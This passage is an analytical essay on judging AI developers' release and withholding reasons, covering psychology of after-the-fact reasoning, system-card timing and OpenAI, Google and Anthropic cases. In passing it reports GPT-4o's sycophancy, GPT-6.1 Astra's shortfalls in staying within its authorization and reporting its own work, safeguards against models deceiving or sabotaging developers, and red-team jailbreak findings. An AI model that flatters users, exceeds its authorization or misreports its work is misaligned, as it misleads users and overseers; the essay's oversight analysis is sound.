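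A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the department's powers. In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argued that export licensing for his encryption software restricted his freedom of speech, and a federal trial judge agreed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, stress that the case left no binding precedent. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which would make a similar argument difficult for Anthropic. A claim that the government was punishing the company for its opinions would test the government's reasons better, because the judge would have to examine the government's motive. Judge Rita Lin did so in the dispute over the Pentagon's designation.

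De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models for security risks and keep some of its tests classified. But she wants it to give developers a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning behind any restriction, with narrow redactions, and let them appeal to another authority. A reasons rule would be hard to apply without this explanation, because a reviewer would have no original reasons to compare with later ones.

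Mark and Scher say a general licensing system for AI models would need a new law, and they worry that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. If Congress passed such a law and left normal court review in place, judges would apply both rules directly to the licensing agency. The developer's case for release would become part of the agency's record, so the developer would have a strong incentive to write it early and include the evidence it wanted a court to see.

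The arrangement is officially voluntary for now. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June, called for a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims mandatory licensing. De Mooy describes a two-week period of restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as part of the same informal process. In such a case, the company formally makes the decision, but officials may have supplied the reason. Each can then refer the public to the other, a version of the buck-passing that Benjamin Eidelson criticized in government agencies. A developer that limits a release at the government's request should at least record who asked and what reason they gave, because there may be no other record.

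## How far reasons given later can be trusted

John Volpe remembered considering other routes around Overton Park, but Judge Brown found nothing in the file to show that he had. Part of the case for discounting late reasons is that people often get their reasons wrong when they sincerely reconstruct them. The arguments about accountability and careful thinking don't depend on this claim, but if it is false, a reviewer has much less reason to doubt an honest executive's account of a release. Psychologists have debated the claim for about fifty years, and the evidence is more mixed than its fame suggests.

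### Reasons for choices people never made

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was preferred by 40%, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

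Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes they meant. A reanalysis of another experiment from the same group found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. The shoppers also had no good reason to prefer any pair, so they may have been unusually likely to invent a reason. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because researchers cited it constantly but nobody was continuing its experiments.

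Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, in some rounds, asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 switched rounds, or 13%. The figure rose to no more than 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

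Most people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the woman they had rejected had. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found them just as detailed, emotional and certain as the others. A reviewer should therefore not treat confidence and detail in an account of a release as evidence that it is true.

The experiment doesn't show how often people are wrong about their reasons for choices they really made, because the researchers had no independent way to learn why anyone preferred a particular face. Johansson and colleagues mentioned, but did not establish, a radical interpretation in which invented reasons are normal and true ones need proof.

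Later experiments have repeated the basic result with consumer choices, moral judgments and reports of medical symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) raised the most serious challenge in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that many people notice the switch and say nothing. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong picture in eight of 30 rounds. Participants spoke up in 56% of the switched rounds. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been switched, the total detected rose to 92%.

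That later test has a weakness, because someone who remembers the pictures could work out afterwards which ones they had not chosen. But the researchers had also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after switched pictures even in rounds where people did not object.

Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment ruled out reluctance to speak up as the explanation. The designs differ enough that both groups could be partly right. People are less likely to doubt a photograph someone has just handed them than one on a screen, and eight switches give them more chances to become suspicious than three. Choice blindness is probably real but much rarer than the 13% detection rate implies.

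Ten people in the 2025 experiment never objected during it, but eight of them said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. Most of the ten assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An employee whose company asks for a paragraph defending last month's launch might play along similarly. Unlike someone who has misremembered, that employee could still tell the truth. Thirty of the 41 people in the experiment mentioned the switches before the researchers revealed them, when asked only whether they had noticed anything special. A reviewer with access to a developer's staff may therefore learn more by asking them an open question in private than by reading the published explanation.

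### Memory after the result is known

Executives who explain a release decision long afterward usually know how the release went. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates. If the students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

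A chief executive whose model has caused no visible harm tends to remember being surer of its safety than she was. If the model has caused harm, her critics tend to think everyone should have foreseen it. A record from before the launch protects a careful developer from this mistaken judgment.

A release decision also differs from choosing a face in ways that should make memory more reliable. The people in the 2005 experiment made quick choices with nothing at stake. A safety committee may spend weeks on written reports and has to put its reasons into words before it votes. Its members can also correct one another's memories afterwards. But five members can vote for release for five different reasons, and whoever writes the explanation a month later will probably give only one.

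### Fixing the reasons in advance

Scientists face a similar problem. A psychologist can run a study, find an unexpected pattern and write the paper as though she had predicted it. Since 2013, some psychology journals have offered registered reports to prevent this. The journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, then promises to publish the study whatever the results.

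In the best-known comparison, published in 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports. At first sight, this suggests that more than half of the successes in ordinary papers would disappear if researchers had to commit to a plan beforehand.

Much of that gap may have other causes. Registered reports get published even when they find nothing, while ordinary studies that find nothing often do not. That alone could produce a large difference, even if no psychologist invented a prediction after seeing the results. The registered reports also included more repeats of earlier studies. In preliminary figures from 2019, Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, counted 42 repeats among 68 registered reports and none among 142 ordinary papers. But registered reports that tested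 something new still had a success rate of only 54%, so repeats explain only a little of the gap.

O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, made a fairer comparison by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. On average, the registered reports fully or partly supported 46% of their hypotheses and the ordinary papers 78%. That gap is much smaller than Scheel's but still large. Weaker research in the registered reports probably doesn't explain it, because in a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared the two kinds of paper and rated the registered reports more rigorous and no less original.

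Researchers can also post a plan in a public registry without any promise from a journal, a practice called preregistration. Comparing preregistered studies with others comes closer to testing the effect of writing a plan down, and the results are less impressive. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes a comparison of psychology studies in which the results supported about 68% of hypotheses whether or not the researchers had registered a plan. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found a negligible difference, and more than two-thirds of the registered studies tested a hypothesis missing from the plan.

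Wiseman and Watt think scrutiny is what's missing. They studied a registry for experiments on psychic powers, whose administrators question nearly every plan before accepting it and then post it where the researchers can't change or withdraw it. The results supported 16% of the hypotheses registered there, compared with 47% in unregistered studies from the same journals. This is suggestive evidence at best, because Watt helped found the registry and researchers chose for themselves whether to use it. The 16% is also well above the roughly 5% expected by chance if psychic powers don't exist, so even a strict registry may not prevent every error.

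OpenAI sets a threshold score before each test, which resembles registering a plan. If Wiseman and Watt are right, that threshold is worth much more when someone outside the testing team has questioned it and nobody can quietly change it later. A developer will sometimes have good reason to depart from its plan, as OpenAI did when it replaced a hacking test for Astra that it no longer trusted. The registry for psychic research deals with unplanned work by making researchers declare whether a study tests a firm prediction or is exploratory. A developer could similarly say which tests it added after seeing the first results.

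### Answering for the process or for the result

People may also reason more carefully if they expect to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that accountability can change how people think or only what they say they think. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares how they reached their conclusion. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move toward it. If they have already committed themselves, they put much of their effort into defending what they did.

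This supports the reasons rule better than the face experiments do. An outsider who asks for a developer's reasons only after launch is asking when people are most likely to become defensive. The same request might improve the decision if the developer knew months beforehand that it was coming.

The audience inside a company can also distort the reasons people give. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group owe their seats to top management and may have a fair idea of what it hopes to hear before a launch. But an advertising meeting differs greatly from a decision about catastrophic risk, where members may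 care more about being right.

Many psychologists have preferred to hold people accountable for their process rather than their results, because pressure over results can make people anxious and reluctant to abandon a failing plan. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that most of the evidence came from single laboratory sessions in which the experimenters already knew the right answers. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

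Accountable forecasters did better than unaccountable ones. Those who answered for accuracy outperformed those who answered for following good forecasting practice, and their lead grew over time. Accountability for process did help forecasters share useful knowledge. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer only for their process stick to standard practice so they can say they did everything expected of them. A developer could likewise complete every form in its safety framework while ignoring a danger that the forms don't cover.

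The forecasters, however, frequently learned how their questions turned out, so the researchers could score their predictions. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and the worst harms may happen once or never. Holding a company to account after a catastrophe would come too late to improve the decision. For those harms, outsiders have to judge a decision mostly by the process behind it. They could still score a developer's smaller predictions, such as whether anyone will break a model's safeguards within a month of launch. A company that keeps getting those wrong would deserve less trust on the larger questions.

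### A good reason found too late

Suppose a developer releases a model in September and says in October that it did so because the safeguards had withstood attacks by outside experts. If only the chief executive's memory supports this, the reason is unreliable. It may be true, but a reviewer can't tell and should look for other evidence. If emails show that the experts had not reported by launch day, the reason is false as an account of the decision. The chief executive might have mixed up the dates, or the company might be offering a pretext.

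In either case, the safeguards may have withstood the attacks. That matters to anyone using the model in October, and a reviewer would be wrong to ignore the evidence because of its date. A court can set late evidence aside because the agency can consider it on remand, but a hospital manager deciding whether to keep using the model can't send the question back to anyone.

Timing can still affect how much the late evidence proves about safety, because a developer facing criticism might run ten new tests and publish only the two that look good. A reviewer should ask whether the public would have heard about a bad result. If outside experts had promised to publish whatever they found, their October report is about as informative as the same report would have been in August.

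A first month without disaster is only weak evidence that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe. If the model had a 1% chance of doing so each year, the chance of a first month without one would still be more than 99.9%. Such a month is better evidence against common problems, such as a tendency to delete customers' files, because those would probably have appeared by then.

Careful and careless decisions can each turn out well or badly. If the October tests are sound, customers have good reason to keep using the September model, even if its developer released it without looking at the evidence. But the tests don't give customers good reason to trust the same people with the next model.

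## Whether system cards and blog posts count as reasons given at the time

An outsider who wants to know why a developer released a model usually has little to read except the system card and the company's blog. Either may record the reasoning behind the decision, or a communications team may have written it after executives had decided. To tell which, a reader can check its date and author, which version of the model it describes, and whether it matches an earlier internal document.

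A system card's publication date does not by itself show whether the card was written before the decision to launch. A card published on launch day must have been drafted earlier, perhaps weeks earlier, but executives may have approved the launch before anyone began the draft. It helps to know both the approval date and the launch date, but companies rarely publish the approval date.

Companies also publish system cards and most safety posts under the company's name, so readers can't tell whether the person who approved the release wrote the stated reason, or even read it. An employee's remark on social media is even further from the decision, though it is sometimes more candid.

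It can be unclear which version of an AI system a developer approved, because developers keep training their models and changing the products around them. Courts seldom face this problem when they review an agency's approval of a highway. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI product that combined several models with a router that chose between them, so OpenAI had to specify in the system card which models its main tests covered. If a developer later lets a model browse the web, the product may become riskier even though everything in the card about the model is still accurate.

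Comparing a system card or blog post with an earlier internal document is the most useful check, but outsiders can rarely do it. A developer can at least say that such a document exists and let somebody see it. For its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave technical employees access to the redacted passages, promised the same access to some outside reviewers, and asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate.

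### An invented release

Suppose a developer tests a model and ships it within three weeks. The tests use a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one stage of its training.

- **March 2:** Testers finish a set of hacking tests on checkpoint A. It scores 41%, below the company's limit of 60%.
- **March 9:** The chief executive approves the release in a signed memo. She gives two reasons: the hacking score, and the company's filters, which blocked nearly all harmful requests in testing.
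- **March 16:** Engineers replace checkpoint A with checkpoint B, which has had two more weeks of training. They test the filters again with the new version but do not repeat the hacking tests.
- **March 20:** The company launches checkpoint B and publishes a system card. It repeats both reasons from the memo and adds that the model will help defenders find security flaws before criminals do.
- **April 20:** After critics complain, the company publishes a blog post. It explains that it set the limit at 60% because professional hackers score about that. It reports that an outside laboratory tested checkpoint B in April and found nothing alarming. It also says that executives considered restricting the model to vetted users.

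The filters are the best reason here because the chief executive relied on them in writing before the launch, and the company tested them with the version it shipped.

The hacking score was just as timely, but it was measured on an earlier checkpoint that nobody outside the company can use. It supports the launch of checkpoint B only if two more weeks of training did not make the model much better at hacking. If an engineer wrote on March 16 that the extra training covered only tone and formatting, the company has a decent argument that the old score still applied. If nobody considered whether the training affected hacking ability, the company had no reason to believe what it told the public about that ability, even if the claim turns out to be true.

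The benefit to defenders is harder to classify. The company gave this reason on launch day, so it is contemporaneous with the launch. But the memo doesn't mention it, so a reviewer who has both documents should treat it as an after-the-fact reason for the March 9 approval, unless the chief executive has other evidence that she had it in mind then. Someone with only the card could not tell that one of its three reasons was given eleven days after the approval.

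In the blog post, the company's account of the 60% limit expands on a reason it had already given, which courts would generally allow. The account would be more convincing with a note from the day the company chose the limit. The laboratory's result is good evidence for keeping the model available, but it can't have influenced a decision made in March. Minutes from March could confirm the claim that executives considered vetted access, but until someone produces them, readers have only the word of a company under criticism.

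### A late card and a card about another version

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within a week made it available to free users of its Gemini app. It published a short model card, Google's term for a system card, on April 16 and a more detailed one later that month. Before the first card appeared, Google told reporters that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

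The card was published 22 days after Google opened the model to the public, so it doesn't show what Google relied on when it did so. The card was early by Google's definition, because general availability did not come until June, but that definition is hard to accept when anyone with a free account could use the model in March. If Google had finished the tests in the card before March 25, it had the evidence on time and was late only in publishing it. Readers could check this if the card gave a date for each test.

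OpenAI published the system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on December 5, 2024, the day it released the full model. But readers noticed that o1 scored worse on some tests than the preview version OpenAI had released earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that some of the results came from an earlier checkpoint, and that the released model was better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that he had drafted a whole review of the card before he realized this. He asked OpenAI which results described the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

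Roon added that the tests for dangerous capabilities were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to show off what it could do. This defense is weak, because certifying a model as safe requires knowing the most it can do, and testing a weaker checkpoint underestimates that. The gap would have mattered less if OpenAI had tested a stronger model than the one it shipped.

A version of the card from later that December does identify which tests OpenAI ran on which checkpoint. OpenAI ran the tests for dangerous capabilities on a near-final checkpoint, and wrote that it had determined the results still applied because the later changes were incremental. OpenAI may well have held this view before the launch. But it needed this judgment to use tests of one model as evidence about another, and readers of the later card couldn't tell when OpenAI had made it.

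### An explanation after the model was gone

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed planned fixes, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin." He was delighted with the second, published on May 2, and compared it to a good report on a computer outage.

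OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to launch the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, so OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable data. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and in the post it calls that the wrong decision.

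This account comes far too late to serve as a justification for the launch. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes had lacked detail, so there was hardly any earlier public reason to compare it with. The account is fairly good evidence of what happened, because OpenAI disclosed that its own experts had doubts and that it had overruled them, which it could have kept quiet.

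Still, a company that has to admit a mistake can pick which one to admit, and listening too closely to users is a forgivable one. The testers' notes and the trial results from before April 24 would show whether the decision depended on that choice. They would also correct for hindsight, which can make a vague complaint about tone look like a clear warning. OpenAI wrote that the testers' comments had hinted at something important, but also that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, where some testers were more worried about tone and style.

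### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a new California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The group argued that the High rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

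OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it calls long-range autonomy. The company had already given this reading on launch day, in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. On this point the card counts as a contemporaneous reason, because it recorded OpenAI's position before the critics replied to the launch.

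In OpenAI's reply, a spokesperson said that substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In the card, OpenAI had written more cautiously that it did not yet have evidence of the ability and lacked robust tests for it. It had credited the Safety Advisory Group with finding the safeguards against malicious hackers sufficient, but had mentioned no finding by the group about autonomy, though the group may well have made one. The experts' confirmation was a new reason unless the group's papers from before February 5 contain that finding, in which case the spokesperson was giving a fuller explanation.

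The card also contained some evidence of long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." It also reported that a US government testing center had seen the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of work. Neither observation proves that the model had as much autonomy as OpenAI's rule required, but it is difficult to say how much the rule required. OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as a research category, an area for which it was still developing tests. It had made an important safeguard depend on an ability it could not yet measure well, so it relied mostly on its experts' judgment.

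When OpenAI settled on its reading matters more than the date of the card. If someone wrote that reading down before the model's hacking scores came in, it was an ordinary clarification. If OpenAI noticed the ambiguity only when it saw that GPT-5.3-Codex would trigger the requirement, the critics have a better case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release.

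The note concerned safeguards for models that OpenAI uses internally, and its employees had been using GPT-5.3-Codex before the launch. A card published on February 5 can therefore count as a reason given at the time of the public release, but not as one given when OpenAI let its own staff use the model.

OpenAI's statements differed in confidence even on launch day. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying the model was the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity." In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High because it could not rule out that level. Since Altman had the authority to decide but the card's writers knew the details, a reviewer would want to see which version appeared in the papers he approved.

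Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August. Clearer wording would help with later models, but it couldn't show how OpenAI had understood the old wording in February.

### Decisions to hold a model back

A company's safety reason for holding a model back deserves the same questions as a reason for releasing one, because the company also earns trust by holding it back. Reviewers may check such a reason less carefully because caution is welcome and seems to harm nobody.

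Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave the model to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work and published a system card. In the card, Anthropic said that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It also said that its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, had not required this decision.

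Anthropic did connect the framework to the limited release, because Mythos Preview was capable enough to require a separate analysis between Risk Reports. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that this analysis came later than the policy required. *Claude Mythos Preview*, hugobowne's notes on the system card, says that Anthropic deployed an early version internally on February 24. The company therefore had about six weeks of experience with some version of the model when it announced the decision.

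If an Anthropic executive someday cites Mythos Preview as proof that the framework can stop a release, anyone can answer by quoting the disclaimer in the company's own system card. Readers can also see from it that Anthropic made the choice at its discretion and could reverse it the same way.

Anthropic's later actions fit the reason it gave. It released a later model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave only trusted partners the form without the extra safeguards. It later used the same arrangement for version 5.1. If Anthropic was worried about the model's abilities in April, better safeguards were a sensible response. But a company may also limit a launch for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Neither the card nor the later release rules those out, though an internal memo from before April 7 might.

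OpenAI published no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra because it never released the model. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal's report appeared. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done.

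Jain gave this explanation after the decision and in response to a leak, but her job put her close to the evidence, and it was clear which version she meant. She was probably telling the truth, because she was describing a fault in her employer's own product shortly before its developer conference. However, the reason also suited OpenAI's public position. Geo News (2026), in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra*, mentions that Altman had joined calls that month for slower AI development.

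Comparisons of Jain's statement with later ones should use her exact words, because journalists paraphrased her differently. Geo News, carrying a Reuters story, attributed the finding of greater deception to the Wall Street Journal, while Ray attributed something similar to Jain. In the remarks Geo News quoted, she spoke more mildly of how the model "communicates back to the user." A reviewer who relied on the paraphrases might later wrongly accuse OpenAI of softening its reason.

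Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected to a private company making it. Leaving the decision to the company also makes its stated reason very hard to check, because subscribers can't test a model that stays inside the company. A false reason for withholding a model does less direct harm than a false reason for releasing one, because it doesn't give anyone access to a dangerous model. But it does harm later, when people who believed it also trust the company's account of its next release.

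On the day of the GPT-6.1 news, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, the company argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. If OpenAI had such a document for GPT-6.1 Astra, it would be a good place to look for the concerns Jain described.

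### Record or advocacy

A contemporaneous record has to exist by the time of the decision. Launch-day system cards meet this test if the decision is the launch itself, but most are probably a little late if it is the chief executive's approval. The choice of date determines whether a card counts as contemporaneous, but not how much weight it deserves.

One argument for counting a system card as a contemporaneous reason comes from how courts treat government agencies. Agencies normally publish their reasons together with their decisions, and judges don't reject an explanation because staff drafted it after the secretary decided. A card released with a model resembles Wilbur Ross's census memorandum, which counted as a reason given at the time. The company can still cancel the launch while its staff are writing the card, as OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, and it has to commit to an explanation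 before it knows what critics will say.

System cards also contain material an advocate would prefer to leave out. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that the people it had recruited to attack one of its safeguards spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get a model to produce forbidden answers. They found six complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the recruits had worked with earlier models and that the results might differ somewhat for the new one. It also gave reasons for going ahead, which readers can dispute. It thought universal jailbreaks would be hard to discover, and that its monitoring would still catch people who used them.

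A public statement can come soon after the thinking it describes. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced a conclusion about Astra's hacking ability that it said it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The card can be called advocacy because its writers already know the release decision. A company usually publishes a card only if it has decided to release the model, and does so partly to show that the release was reasonable. The public therefore sees a long series of cards that support release, and would see much the same series if half the decisions had been careless. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI described the jailbreaks as no obstacle to the launch, but readers could not tell whether anyone inside the company had disagreed.

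The comparison with agencies is also weaker support for the system card than it first appears. A card is like Ross's memorandum would have been if his challengers had never obtained the older documents. California now penalizes misleading statements about compliance, so company lawyers have good reason to review a card line by line, which probably makes it more accurate but less frank.

The advocacy argument is persuasive about the limits of what a card can prove, but it doesn't justify ignoring the card. Outsiders should treat the reason in a launch-day card as the one the company gave, and hold the company to it. They shouldn't treat the card as proof that the people who approved the release relied on that reason, unless an older record supports it. A reviewer can use a card against a developer straight away, for example when it reports tests of the wrong checkpoint or the company later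 gives a different reason, but should ask for more evidence before crediting the developer with careful deliberation. Developers may find this lopsided, but they have the older documents and can show them to an independent reviewer whenever they like.

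## What to conclude when no record of the reasons exists

A developer cannot always produce older documents to support its account of a release. In the invented release, the company wrote in its April blog post that executives had considered restricting the model to vetted users. Suppose a reviewer is allowed to read the company's papers from before the launch and finds nothing about vetted access. The executives may never have discussed it, or they may have discussed it for an hour over lunch or written a memo the company has not shown her.

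When no record gives reasons for or against vetted access, a reviewer can treat the release decision as unreasoned on that point, question the people who made it, infer that they never considered vetted access, or presume that they followed a proper process. Each approach is reasonable in some circumstances, and the reviewer can combine them.

### What a gap in the file can mean

When an agency has no record of its reasons, a reviewing court would usually treat the decision as unreasoned and send it back. If the reviewer of an AI release does the same, she doesn't have to guess what anyone was thinking, and the consequences of a missing record fall on the people who could most easily have made one. But this only settles what the company may take credit for, and the executives might still have discussed the release very well. The reviewer can accurately write that the company has not shown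 that they considered vetted access, but she would be claiming more than she knows if she wrote that they released the model without considering it.

This treatment is fairest when the company had promised to keep a record. OpenAI commits to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, so a reviewer could fairly give it no credit for advice it couldn't document. A six-person startup that made no such promise has a better excuse, and the reviewer could let it prove in other ways that the discussion took place, as audit regulators do.

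A reviewer can recover a discussion that nobody wrote down by questioning the people involved, as the Memphis judge was allowed to do with John Volpe. Questions work best when they ask for details that somebody else can confirm or deny. A chief executive asked why she rejected vetted access will probably give a fluent answer whether or not it is true. If the reviewer asks her who raised the idea, in which week, and who argued against it, he can check her answers by asking the others the same questions. He should interview them early and separately, since colleagues who have had a month to talk will tend to agree.

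A missing record is stronger evidence that nobody considered vetted access when the company reliably writes down the options its executives consider. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the executives considered it, then reads every paper and finds no mention of it. If the company writes down 90% of the options its executives consider, the chance falls to about 9%. If it writes down only half, the chance falls to about 33%.

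She also has to allow for records the company withholds. If it writes down 90% of such discussions but would show her only 60% of the records, she would see no record of 46% of the discussions that took place. An empty file would then lower the chance that there was a discussion only to about 32%. The percentages are made up, but they show why a reviewer can infer much more from a gap in a complete and carefully kept file than from one in a folder the company selected for her.

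The worse a company's records are, the less a missing record supports the inference that the company had no reasons at the time. A reviewer who relied on that inference alone would reward sloppy record-keeping. She can avoid this by also refusing to credit the company with reasoning it can't show.

A reviewer of AI companies also needs some version of the courts' presumption of regularity, because she can't investigate every unsigned form and most missing papers probably have ordinary explanations. The presumption is riskier for a developer's most important decisions, because agency officials work under procedures that Congress or the courts can enforce, while OpenAI's chief executive can act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation.

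### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. The New York Times described the board in a June 2024 story carried by the NZ Herald. Insiders have since described several occasions when the board's approval was missing or in doubt.

In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Ronan Farrow, who worked on a 2026 New Yorker investigation that covered the episode, as writing that Toner asked for documentation and found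 that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved.

A director who assumed the proper process had been followed would have believed Altman that all three enhancements had been approved. Toner could check because she was entitled to ask for the papers and knew which ones should exist. The papers, as described, don't show why the approvals were missing. The committee might have refused the other two enhancements or not reached them yet, and Altman might have been misinformed, but in each case what he told the directors was wrong.

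Toner was not a neutral witness. Fortune (2024) called her one of the ringleaders of the directors' brief removal of Altman in November 2023. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions." OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to the subject, and that an independent review had concluded that concerns about product safety were not behind the directors' decision to fire Altman (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). The review's conclusion may be true, but it does not show how many enhancements the committee had approved.

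Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified about another model in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the company's nonprofit mission. In a video deposition played in federal court in Oakland on May 6, 2026, Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board.

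Mira Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported that Murati found "misalignment" between Kwon's and Altman's accounts and, to be safe, made sure the committee reviewed the model. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she said no.

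Murati caught the discrepancy because Altman's claim was about someone else's decision, and she could ask that person. If she had taken his word, the company might have had neither a safety review nor a legal memo on file. A reviewer reading that file years later would have struggled to tell whether the release was exempt or everyone had skipped the review.

Her testimony is good evidence that Altman's account differed from Kwon's, but weaker evidence that Altman lied. Peters described it as lying, while *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) at one point used the milder word "incorrectly." Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon could have told them different things. An email from Kwon written at the time would help more than any further testimony.

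Murati now runs a competing company, which gives her a possible motive, but she doesn't seem to have simply been helping one side. She criticized the directors for firing Altman, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* mentions that she also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives.

Altman testified later in the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company. Musk's motive is a fair reason for caution about how his lawyers selected testimony, but it has little bearing on whether Murati and Kwon had the conversation she described.

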